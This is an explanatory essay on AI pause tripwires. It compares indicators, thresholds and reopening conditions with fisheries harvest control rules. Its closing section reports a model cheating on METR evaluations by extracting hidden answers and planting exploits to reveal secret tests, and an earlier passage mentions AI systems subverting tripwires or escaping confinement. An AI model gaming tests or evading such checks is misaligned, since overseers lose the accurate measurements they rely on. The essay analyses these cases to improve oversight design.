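# Tripwires for pausing AI: how thresholds are set and when they change outcomes

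## What a tripwire is and what must hold for it to work

In AI governance, a tripwire is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires a specified activity to stop when a monitored quantity crosses a threshold. The activity may be training a new AI model, releasing it to customers, or using it inside the company that built it. People fix the rule early because stopping becomes harder once they have a finished product to sell or a rival close behind. Other fields have used such rules for longer. Fisheries managers reduce catches or close a fishery when the estimated stock falls below an agreed reference point, and chemical plants shut down automatically when a pressure or temperature leaves its safe range.

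A complete tripwire has five parts:

- an indicator, the quantity that someone monitors, such as a test score or a count of incidents;
- a threshold, the value of the indicator at which the response is due;
- a response, meaning the stop and the exact activity it covers (the controlled activity);
- a decider, the person or body that rules on whether the indicator has crossed the threshold;
- a reopening condition, which is what somebody must show before the activity may resume.

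A tripwire needs a named decider and a reopening condition, though the rule can look complete on paper without them. If nobody has been named to decide, whoever stands to lose most from a stop can dispute every reading of the indicator. A stop with no reopening condition lasts roughly until people lose patience with it.

### Terms from AI development

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of what such models can currently do. To train a model, the developer uses software that adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called model weights, until its outputs fit the examples or goals the developer has chosen. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model and can also undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

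Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The model is therefore already acting while it trains, sometimes with tools and access to other computers, and halting sales would not stop this. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff. Public deployment is its release to outsiders, either as a service or, for an open model, by publishing the weights. Developers also run capability evaluations, which test a model for a specific ability, such as answering virology questions or breaking into a practice computer network.

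### One commitment worked through

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, set out a sample commitment in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. It covers an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and few of those would want to. If a model could coach any determined user, people who want to make one would no longer lack the knowledge.

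The indicator is the model's ability to coach a novice through the whole job. Nobody can measure that directly, since the ideal experiment would have novices build and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without it. Karnofsky listed substitutes, ranging from realistic but expensive tests to rough but cheap ones. Novices could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. A human expert could play the part of the model over a chat service, which would show where in the process advice helps most. The cheapest tests ask the model chemistry and biology questions, and these were the most common in 2024. Their designers make them easier than the real task, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model could coach a novice through the whole job.

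Karnofsky based the threshold on a hypothetical user who has a college education, no deep relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses the threshold if it gives that user a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The figures are illustrative, and he left open how much damage counts as catastrophic. A developer can also act before a model reaches the threshold, when tests suggest that the capability is near. The margin is the distance between that earlier point and the threshold.

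In a second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed supplementing the easier tests with "limit evals", the hardest evaluations that anyone could in principle run and use. In this case, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model passed, no remaining practical test could show it to be harmless, and Karnofsky argued that the developer should then act as though the danger were probably real.

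A developer whose model crosses the threshold may release it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice out of it. It may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them, since someone who steals the weights can use the model even if it was never released. If the developer can't meet these conditions, it should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which in Karnofsky's view probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear. A developer therefore has to stop only if its safeguards aren't ready.

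Karnofsky left open who would decide, writing that "a company or regulator" might adopt the rule. Under the voluntary policies of the time, companies judged themselves, though they made some provision for telling their boards and intended to bring in outside auditors. He thought long-term success would depend on qualified external auditors and regulation.

Under the reopening condition, the developer may resume once both safeguards are in place. A red team would have to try to defeat the protections and fail. The developer could check the security of its weights against guidelines published by RAND, a research organisation. The stop has no end date and could be long. In 2024 users could still "jailbreak" leading models, getting past their refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, and Karnofsky saw no guarantee of a solution by any particular time. He also accepted that early voluntary commitments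 might contain an escape clause allowing a developer to continue if a rival outside the commitment is close to building more capable models.

His terms differ slightly from the five-part definition. He uses "tripwire" for the capability alone and calls the whole rule an if-then commitment: if a model has a given capability, specified safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if necessary to put them in place.

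### Pauses, red lines and alarms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to begin immediately, and neither its start nor its minimum length depended on test results. An unconditional pause like this is simple to explain, and companies can't avoid it by gaming an evaluation. A tripwire requires no pause until an indicator crosses a threshold, so safety researchers can keep working with more capable models in the meantime, but it depends on somebody noticing the crossing in time.

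A red line is ordinarily a declaration that AI must not go past some point. It becomes a tripwire only when someone attaches a response to it. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, came close to having no attached response. It named critical capability levels and a range of safeguards but left the company to match them case by case. Usage varies, though, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, uses "red lines" to mean thresholds that trigger large responses from developers or governments. The researchers were divided on whether such lines would work, and a former employee of a frontier laboratory described them as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

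An alarm informs people and leaves the next step to them. Industrial plants commonly use both alarms and automatic shutdowns, with the alarm set to sound first so that an operator can correct the fault and avoid an expensive shutdown. Some AI thresholds are alarms. When Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models in 2024, it deliberately set a low bar for misuse. A model that reached the bar would have prompted discussion with experts and a review of transcripts, but nothing would have stopped at that point.

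### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "tripwire" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for tests built into an AI project that would shut it down if triggered. John Danaher's summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, lists three types: detectors for attempts to escape confinement, regular tests for new abilities or suspiciously fast improvement, and monitoring of the system's internal processing. Bostrom saw a risk that an advanced system might subvert the tripwire, or that developers might lose patience with one that kept interrupting them.

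In 2023 people began applying the idea to the organisations that run AI systems rather than to the systems themselves. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Between the two, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, asked major companies to make "if-then" commitments stating which safety measures they would take if they found specific red-line capabilities in their systems. Karnofsky credits that paper with the term.

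Sixteen companies then made commitments of this kind in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to publish how they would respond. In the extreme, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. Each company would set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The UK government reported that 27 nations at the same summit agreed to work on shared thresholds. If-then commitments remain a key part of developers' safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though several companies have since changed what they promise to do.

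### Agreement without a forecast

Tripwires appeal mainly because people who disagree about when danger will come can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who expects a weapons-capable model next year can sign Karnofsky's commitment because they expect it to require serious safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such a model is decades off, or impossible, can sign expecting little more than some testing. Bengio and colleagues made the same case for regulation. Requirements that take effect automatically at capability milestones become strict if progress is fast and relax if it is slow, so legislators don't have to agree on a forecast first.

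That agreement is partly superficial, because a sceptic who signs expects never to have to pause. The quarrel can return as a dispute over whether a particular test result counts. A shared rule also doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof. Under a tripwire, work continues until a test gives a reason to stop. *Taking control* (2023), a critique of company scaling policies, objects that this treats advanced AI as safe until someone shows otherwise. Bengio and colleagues shared some of this worry, and alongside their if-then commitments they wanted developers to have to show that their plans kept risk within acceptable limits.

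A tripwire can also be useful without stopping anything. A developer that expects to reach, in a few years, a threshold that it may not cross without certain safeguards has a reason to start building them now. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready. This is why Karnofsky wanted tripwires only where the safeguards are hard to build; if a safeguard is quick and easy, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. But the developer has less reason to prepare once it no longer believes that the stop would happen.

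### Six premises

For the stop itself to reduce harm, six things must be true:

1. The indicator tracks the danger.
2. It reaches the threshold early enough for people to act.
3. Crossing the threshold leads to a stop.
4. The stopped activity carries much of the risk.
5. Others do not take the activity up instead.
6. The stop lasts until something has improved.

A tripwire works only if all six premises hold, so it can be more likely to fail than to work even when each premise is likely to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold about 26 per cent of the time.

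An indicator can understate or overstate a model's capabilities. A model that fails a test may succeed with different prompts, further training or better tools, and a model that passes may be repeating memorised solutions. Bengio and colleagues write that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A more precise indicator can still mislead, and may mislead more. Discussing the risk that AI might improve itself at runaway speed, one researcher in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from that danger. Some harms have no good indicator. Karnofsky thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for damage that builds up through many small incidents.

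Timing matters most when the harm is irreversible. *Taking control* points out that waiting for a risk to materialise cannot work if the risk is extinction. The usual answer is to leave a margin between the tripwire and the harm, and Bengio and colleagues called for large margins for as long as tests remain poor. But a wide margin halts work that might have been harmless, which gives people a motive to dispute the measurement.

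When a developer decides whether its own model has reached a threshold, a more demanding required response gives it a stronger incentive not to declare that it has, which can affect whether a pause happens at all. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 policy revision, one justification for the change was that the old policy had given Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

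The premise that the stopped activity carries much of the risk gets too little attention, because a rule can appear to work even when that premise is false. The indicator crosses the threshold, the decider acts and the activity stops, but the danger barely falls. If the main danger from the weapons adviser is theft of its weights, halting public sales leaves most of the risk in place. A ban on release does the same when the harm could come from internal use or from the training run. No developer's stop reduces the outside risk, meaning the same harm from sources the tripwire cannot stop, such as a rival's model or an open one that people have already downloaded.

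Leakage, the part of the risk that reappears when others take up the stopped activity, shrinks the benefit further. If the controlled activity accounts for 30 per cent of the hazard (the chance per month that the harm occurs) and half of that reappears at competitors, a perfectly observed stop lowers the hazard by 15 per cent. Karnofsky expected any given set of capabilities to become cheaper to produce over time and to attract more developers, which would increase leakage. *Superintelligence 13*, an early reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that tripwires seem only to stall a dangerous system until someone less careful overtakes its makers.

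Finally, the value of a stop depends on what people do during it. If work resumes with the same safeguards, tests and competitors, the hazard returns to its old level and the stop has mostly postponed the harm. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be able to halt development "until adequate protections are ready", which ties the restart to an improvement. A stop of fixed length ends on schedule even if protections have not improved.

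## How fisheries set limits and close a fishery

Fisheries managers build a tripwire in four steps. They model how a fish stock grows, derive reference points from the model, estimate how many fish there are now, and put that estimate into a harvest control rule. The rule is a formula, agreed by the parties in advance, that converts the estimate into a permitted catch. If the permitted catch is zero, the fishery closes.

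### Modelling the stock

A stock that nobody fishes grows until it runs short of food and space. The simplest model of this, logistic growth, has two parameters. The growth rate, r, is how fast a small stock grows when nothing holds it back. The carrying capacity, K, is the size at which it stops growing. If the stock now weighs B tonnes, in one year it adds

growth = r × B × (1 − B/K)

Let r be 0.4 a year and K be 1,000 tonnes. A stock of 100 tonnes adds 36 tonnes a year, because there are few fish to breed. A stock of 900 tonnes also adds 36 tonnes, because the fish are crowded. Growth peaks at 500 tonnes, half of K, where the stock adds 100 tonnes a year. If the fleet catches exactly that much each year, the stock stays at 500 tonnes. This largest sustainable catch is the maximum sustainable yield, or MSY. The fishing rate, here the share of the stock that the fleet catches in a year,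 is then 100/500, or 0.2.

Under the same equation, a stock settles at K × (1 − F/r) tonnes if a fleet catches a constant share F of it every year. The example stock settles at 750 tonnes at a rate of 0.1 and at 250 tonnes at 0.3, and it dies out at 0.4 or more.

Fixing the rate is safer than fixing the tonnage. Suppose the fleet takes 100 tonnes every year and a bad season leaves only 450 tonnes of fish. The stock adds 99 tonnes but the fleet takes 100, and the shortfall widens each year until no fish are left. At a constant rate of 0.2, the fleet would take 90 tonnes and the stock would recover.

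Real stocks fit the model less neatly. *The Development and Diversity of Reference Points*, a manual from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), warns that scientists can tell which growth model suits a fishery only after fleets have overfished it, because until then the data don't cover fishing effort above the level that gives maximum sustainable yield (MSY). Even afterwards, scientists would rarely be able to estimate that level to within 20 per cent. MSY reference points also become outdated as the sea changes. *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022), from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches in the Northeast Atlantic, treats them as generally valid for no more than five to ten years.

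### Limit, target and trigger

A target reference point is a state that managers aim for, and a limit reference point is one they try to avoid. They start to cut fishing at a trigger point between the two. Managers can express each point as a stock size or a fishing rate, so a limit is either a minimum stock size or a maximum fishing rate.

ICES sets the stock-size limit where there is a high risk of reduced recruitment, meaning that fewer young fish join the stock. Scientists find limits by looking at what happened to real stocks at low numbers, because the logistic equation doesn't show where this risk becomes high. Under the equation, the example stock still adds 64 tonnes a year at 200 tonnes. FAO cites a survey of 91 data sets from Europe and North America, which suggested a limit of 20 per cent of the unfished stock for species of average resilience and 30 per cent for little-known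 stocks. The illustrative limit here is 200 tonnes, which is 20 per cent of the unfished 1,000 tonnes.

| Reference point | Stock size (tonnes) | Fishing rate that holds the stock there |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 500 | 0.20 |
| Trigger | 278 | 0.29 |
| Limit | 200 | 0.32 |

The trigger of 278 tonnes comes from a formula for measurement error, explained below.

Under the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, the fishing rate that gives MSY is a minimum standard for limits, so managers of the example stock should aim below 0.2. How far below depends on how well they can measure the rate. If they accept a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, as in an FAO illustration, and errors follow a bell curve, they should aim for about 0.16 when the typical error is 20 per cent and about 0.13 when it is 40 per cent. The long-run catch would then be about 96 or 88 tonnes a year, respectively, instead of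 100. The loss is small because the growth curve is nearly flat around its peak.

### Measurement error and the margin

Nobody can count the fish. Scientists estimate the stock from catch records, the ages of the fish that boats land, and surveys with nets or sonar. An estimate of 210 tonnes could easily come from a stock of 180, which is already below the limit. ICES therefore adds a precautionary buffer above the limit:

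trigger = limit × exp(1.645σ)

The uncertainty of the estimate, σ, is the standard error of the logarithm of stock size. If σ is 0.2, the estimate is typically wrong by about 20 per cent in either direction, and the trigger is 200 × exp(0.329), or about 278 tonnes.

The 1.645 comes from the bell curve, in which 5 per cent of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. An estimate of exactly 278 tonnes therefore means about a 5 per cent chance that the true stock is below 200 tonnes. If the estimate is 278 tonnes or more, scientists can be at least 95 per cent sure that the stock is above its limit, as Magnusson explains in *Bpa from Blim*, the documentation for a program that calculates the buffer.

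The 5 per cent figure is a policy choice. Managers who would accept only a 1 per cent chance would replace 1.645 with 2.326, which raises the trigger to about 318 tonnes. Data quality matters even more. With σ at 0.1 the trigger falls to 236 tonnes, and at 0.4 it rises to 386. A fishery with good surveys can therefore keep fishing at stock sizes that would force a poorly surveyed fishery to cut back.

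When ICES has enough data, it works out how far the stock would fluctuate if boats fished at the MSY rate, and sets the trigger at the bottom of that normal range. It normally uses this buffer as the trigger only if it has too little data to do that.

The formula also covers only one source of error, uncertainty about the present stock. Its σ measures that uncertainty on the assumption that the scientists' model is right, so it makes no allowance for a wrong growth model or a misplaced limit. *The politics, science and policy of reference points for resource management* (2013), an editorial in *Environmental Conservation*, describes a remedy called an operational control point. Managers set it on the cautious side of the calculated reference point, after consulting the industry and simulating the fishery under several models. In British Columbia's sablefish fishery, such points reduced economic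 losses and left a negligible probability of breaching an important limit.

Catch limits also lag behind the state of the stock. An ICES assessment in 2020 might use data up to 2019 to set the catch for 2021, by which time the stock may have changed. ICES's 2024 *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference points* recommended building this lag into the calculation of safe fishing rates.

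### The harvest control rule

At or above the trigger, the ICES rule allows fishing at the MSY rate. Below it, the rate falls in proportion to the stock:

fishing rate = 0.2 × estimated stock / 278

An estimate of 240 tonnes gives a rate of 0.17 and a catch of 41 tonnes. At the 200-tonne limit, the formula would still give a rate of 0.14 rather than zero. In a separate step for very low stocks, ICES advises a zero catch if no fishing rate would bring the stock back above its limit by the end of the following year. The example uses a simpler, stricter rule that closes the fishery whenever the estimate is below 200 tonnes.

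The alternative is an on-off rule that allows the full rate of 0.2 until the estimate falls below a set value, then stops all fishing. Managers could use either the limit or the trigger as that value. The table gives the permitted catch in tonnes under each rule.

| Estimated stock | Ramp, closing at 200 | Switch at 200 | Switch at 278 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
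| 270 | 52 | 54 | 0 |
| 240 | 41 | 48 | 0 |
| 205 | 30 | 41 | 0 |
| 190 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that closes the fishery only at the limit leaves no margin. Boats fish at the full rate until the stock falls to the size at which managers expect serious harm, and measurement error can delay the closure further. If the true stock is 190 tonnes and σ is 0.2, the estimate will be above the 200-tonne limit about 40 per cent of the time.

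Moving the switch up to the trigger creates the opposite problem. If the true stock is 300 tonnes, the estimate will still fall below the 278-tonne trigger about 35 per cent of the time, and each time the whole fleet will stay in port because of a measurement error. Under the ramp, an estimate of 270 instead of 300 reduces the fleet's catch by 8 tonnes. The ramp also gives people less reason to dispute the estimate, since a difference of one or two tonnes hardly changes the catch.

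The switch at the trigger rebuilds the stock fastest. If the stock is at 220 tonnes and the estimates are accurate, a full closure brings it back above 278 tonnes in one year, compared with two years for the ramp and three for the switch at the limit. A ramp is attractive when measurements are noisy, closures are expensive and a little fishing does little harm. The case for a switch is stronger when even a small amount of the activity could do serious damage.

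Even with this ramp, the catch drops from about 29 tonnes to nothing at a stock of 200 tonnes. The US rule for Pacific sardine avoids such a drop by reducing the catch smoothly to zero as the stock approaches a cutoff of 150,000 tonnes. As Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues explain in *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management*, managers subtract the cutoff from the estimated stock and allow boats to take between 5 and 20 per cent of the remainder, depending on the sea temperature. They multiply the result by 0.87 for the share of the stock in US waters. With a stock of 400,000 tonnes and a 15 per cent rate, the catch would be about 32,600 tonnes. In April 2015 the estimate dropped below the cutoff and managers quickly closed the fishery.

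Other rules never close the fishery. The 2008 plan for North Sea cod set a fishing rate of 0.4 for a healthy stock and 0.2 for a stock below its limit, although scientists had been recommending a complete stop since 2001. Northeast Arctic cod has a ramp like the ICES one, but the plan normally limits changes in the catch to 10 per cent a year. Kvamsdal and colleagues found such provisions, which weaken the link between the indicator and the catch, in all six cases they examined.

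Ramps are popular, but there is limited evidence on which shape of rule works best. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Control Rules* reports a study of Pacific tuna in which ramps generally left more fish in the sea than a constant rule, with only slightly smaller catches. The study didn't compare either with an on-off switch. The 2024 ICES workshop calculated reference points for more than 20 stocks and found that results were not very sensitive to the trigger value. It also found benefits in fishing below the MSY rate, though catches were smaller in the short term. If that holds generally, how hard a fleet fishes in ordinary years may matter more than exactly when managers begin to cut.

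### Testing a rule before adopting it

Testing a rule by closing a real fishery would be slow and expensive, so scientists first try candidate rules on simulated stocks, a method called management strategy evaluation. Because the stock is simulated, they know its true size. For each simulated year, they generate survey data with realistic errors, estimate the stock from those data, apply the rule, subtract the catch and let the remaining fish breed. They repeat this over decades and many random runs, then again with different assumptions, such as slower growth or a biased survey. Finally, they compare the rules by how often the stock fell below its limit, how much the fleet caught, and how widely the catch varied.

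*Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, 2014) sets out best practice for testing a management strategy, which it defines as the data collection, the analysis and the harvest control rule (the formula for setting catch limits) together. Icelandic capelin shows why the test should include all three. From 1979 managers aimed to leave 400,000 tonnes of capelin to spawn each year. But they set preliminary quotas before they knew the condition of the stock, and the stock collapsed, leading to a moratorium in 1982 and another in the early 1990s. Both times managers kept the 400,000-tonne rule and changed the information behind the preliminary quota.

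*Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF2)* (Lordan, Orio and colleagues, 2022) reports the criteria for the largest test among recent ICES work, which covered 64 stocks. A system of reference points had to keep the chance of a stock falling below the limit to 5 per cent, deliver at least 95 per cent of the maximum long-term catch, and give a high probability of staying above 80 per cent of the target stock size. The best choice depended on how productive the species was. The workshop wanted more work on the simulation before ICES adopted the conclusions, and participants couldn't agree on how to define the limit. One proposal would have set it as a fraction of the unfished stock for about two thirds of the best-assessed stocks. But boats have fished species such as North Sea cod for so long that it is hard to know how large the unfished stock would be.

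Simulations can also make a rule look better than it is. In many of them, the analysts who estimate the stock use the same assumptions that generated it, which real scientists can't do. IOTC's *Operating Models*, training material from the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, compares this to giving a student the questions before the test. A rule that fails in simulation is probably bad, but passing shows only that it works under the conditions included in the simulation.

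### From F0.1 to the 1995 agreement

Fishery commissions widely used maximum sustainable yield (MSY) as a target in the 1960s and 1970s, with poor results. Fleets exceeded the target while catches were high and were then hard to shrink, and scientists began looking for a more cautious approach.

In 1973 John Gulland and a colleague proposed a fishing rate called F0.1. It comes from a curve that plots yield per recruit, the average weight of catch from each young fish that joins the stock, against the fishing rate. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens as boats catch more fish before they have grown. F0.1 is the rate at which the slope has fallen to a tenth of its starting value. If the first unit of fishing on an untouched stock adds 10 kilograms to the catch, managers stop increasing fishing when one more unit would add only 1 kilogram. The choice of a tenth was arbitrary and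 reflected a guess about when administrators would no longer find extra fishing worth the cost.

According to the 2013 editorial, F0.1 was not implemented because people feared that large yearly changes in quotas would hurt the industry. FAO, however, reports that many Northwest Atlantic fisheries used F0.1 and that eastern Canada often based its quotas on it. The editorial's description of Canada in the 1990s helps to reconcile the two accounts. Scientists calculated F0.1, but officials applied a "50% rule" that moved the fishing rate only halfway towards it each year. With F0.1 at 0.2, a fishing rate of 0.6 would drop to 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.25, without ever quite reaching 0.2. The editorial concludes that the rule allowed overfishing to continue and contributed to the loss of numerous fisheries. FAO adds that boats under-reported their catches, so actual fishing rates probably exceeded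 the official ones.

The International Whaling Commission had gone further towards an automatic rule. Its New Management Procedure capped the catch at 90 per cent of maximum sustainable yield (MSY), and lowered that cap by a tenth of its full value for every 1 per cent that the stock fell below its MSY level. No catch was allowed from a stock 10 per cent or more below that level.

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement, adopted in 1995 and in force since 2001, covers stocks that migrate widely or straddle the boundary between national waters and the high seas. It requires states to determine reference points for each stock and the action they will take if fishing exceeds them (United Nations, 1995). States must act before that happens if they can, and "without delay" if it does. They may not postpone action because scientific information is lacking. Some countries have since added duties in national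 law. In Canada, 2019 amendments to the Fisheries Act introduced legal requirements to keep stocks from falling below their limits and to rebuild those that do, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advice on Guidance for Limit Reference Points* (2023).

By 2013 reference points were still rare outside fisheries. The editorial in *Environmental Conservation* proposed using them for any managed resource, and suggested they could be set for social as well as biological conditions. It argued against "balancing" conservation and profit each year, because each compromise takes a little more of the stock. Instead, users would be free to pursue profit as long as they stayed on the safe side of a limit.

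### What carries over to AI and what does not

Applying this method to AI is an analogy, not an established practice. A model's dangerous capability takes the place of the fish stock, but the risk grows as capability rises, whereas the risk of overfishing grows as the stock falls. The trigger for AI therefore has to lie below the limit.

The fisheries practice of separating limits from triggers applies well to AI. In Karnofsky's weapons example, the limit is a 10 per cent chance of success for a novice, and the trigger is the earlier test result that prompts a developer to act. The practice of testing the whole strategy also applies well. Before relying on a tripwire, a developer could simulate what happens when evaluations miss a capability, results arrive late, or managers take a month to decide.

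The buffer formula only partly applies to AI. It assumes that an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but AI evaluations often understate what a model can do. A margin for AI has to allow for that bias as well as random error, and nobody has decades of survey data from which to estimate σ for AI evaluations.

Ramps, which tighten restrictions gradually, make more sense for AI where harm grows with how many users a model has or how many tasks it carries out. Halving a model's sales may not halve the risk in the way that halving a catch halves the number of fish killed, and it does nothing to prevent theft of the weights.

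The largest gap is in the evidence for the limit itself. Fisheries scientists could set it at 20 per cent of the unfished stock because they had long records from many fisheries, including some that had collapsed. Developers have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the capability at which serious harm begins, so they have to argue for a limit from scenarios and expert judgement. In this respect a frontier AI model is more like a newly discovered stock than like North Sea cod. For new fisheries, the United Nations agreement requires cautious catch limits from the start, which stay in force until there are enough data to assess the effects of fishing. Its guidelines also allow provisional reference points borrowed from similar, better-known stocks, if monitoring is closer than usual.

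A closure also gives a fish stock a chance to grow back. Norwegian spring-spawning herring collapsed in the 1960s and recovered by the mid-1990s after a moratorium and strict catch limits, helped by an exceptionally large generation of young fish in 1983. Some closed stocks have failed to recover, and ICES notes that natural changes in a stock can exceed the effect of fishing from one year to the next. But managers can plan to reopen a fishery when the stock has grown back past its reference point. An AI pause doesn't lower a model's existing capability. The weights still exist, and the model would get the same test score on the last day of the pause as on the first. The condition for ending the pause therefore has to depend on something else, such as the model's safeguards.

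Finally, a closure can prevent only the fish deaths that its rule covers. In 2005 boats landed an estimated 641,000 tonnes of Northeast Arctic cod, and about a quarter of it (166,000 tonnes) went unreported. Managers could estimate how much fishing was escaping their quotas, and compliance was good after they dealt with the problem. AI developers have no comparable estimate of how much of the total risk comes from the activity that their own tripwire would stop.

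## Which indicator to watch

An AI tripwire needs an indicator that should change before the harm occurs. Fisheries managers can estimate the size of the fish stock they want to protect, but nobody can measure an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. There are five main kinds of indicator.

| Indicator | What it measures | When it moves | How it can be wrong | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
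| Training compute | Calculation used to build the model | Before or during training | Capability can rise without it | Regulators, with records of chips and electricity |
| Capability test scores | What the model does in a test | During or after training | The test is too easy, or the model cheats or holds back | Outside testers who have access to the model |
| Estimated risk | Probability and size of a harm | Whenever an assumption changes | Errors in the assumptions multiply | Experts who can see the assumptions |
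| Incidents and near misses | Harm, or behaviour close to it | After something goes wrong | People miss incidents or don't report them | Victims and investigators, if they can see the logs |
| Rate of AI progress | How fast new models improve | After several new models | The newest models are secret and the cause is unclear | Very few people outside the developer |

### Training compute

Three laws use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Under all three laws, crossing the threshold brings extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but does not require the developer to stop.

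A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just above the EU threshold and about an eighth of the American one.

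Compute is easy to verify because large training runs need so much equipment. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a developer needs about 29,000 chips running for 100 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Chip purchases on that scale leave records, and the data center uses a lot of electricity.

Compute is a weak proxy for danger. Better algorithms and data can produce the same capability with less compute, so each year more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that better prompts, supporting software and outside tools can also make a model more capable without further training. A small model trained on biology data could be more dangerous than a much larger one trained to translate.

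A developer can also keep its compute just under the threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that companies may game any classification threshold to reduce their regulatory burden. Compute is therefore most useful as an easy, early filter for deciding whose models need closer testing.

### Test scores and limit evals

Capability tests are more closely related to the danger, but their scores don't measure risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concluded that benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, mainly indicate whether a capability exists. They reveal little about how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Benchmarks also saturate, which means that once models get nearly everything right, scores can barely rise however much the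 models improve.

Designers can also use the limit evals that Karnofsky proposed, the hardest tests that anyone could run, to decide what cheaper tests should measure. They first identify a skill that a model would need to pass the limit eval. To coach an amateur through making a weapon, for instance, a model might need to work out why a laboratory procedure had failed. They then build a cheap test of that skill. A model that fails it would presumably fail the limit eval too, so the developer can put off the expensive experiment.

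This works only if the skill is a prerequisite. A model that can't diagnose a failed procedure might still succeed by suggesting an easier one. Passing a limit eval doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, because helping someone in a controlled experiment differs from helping them in the world.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces one of the best-known capability indicators. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR times people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times, and reads off the time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

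This looks like a good basis for a tripwire. The unit is easy to understand, and the horizon has been doubling about every four months. Suppose a developer had promised to stop if a model's horizon reached 40 hours, roughly a working week.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. It also hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a task's secret tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

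| How METR scored cheating | Horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Tripwire at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | Work continues |
| Left out of the data | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | Work stops |
| As a success | Over 270 | None given | Work stops |

METR called none of these figures robust. If the horizon doubles every four months, going from 11.3 to 71 hours takes more than ten months, so the choice of scoring method could cancel out a margin of that length.

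METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest figure. This is reasonable, since a model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the model may still be able to do it, and finding exploits in a test environment is itself a worrying skill. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. A developer that could choose the method after seeing the results would have a strong commercial reason to choose the one that let work continue.

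The rule would also have to specify how to handle uncertainty. If work must stop whenever any part of the interval reaches 40 hours, it stops even when cheating counts as failure. If work stops only when the whole interval is above 40 hours, it continues under both methods that produced an interval.

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, not on the horizon. If the 40-hour tripwire was meant to detect the ability to fully automate AI research, and METR was right, two of the three scoring methods would have produced a false alarm.

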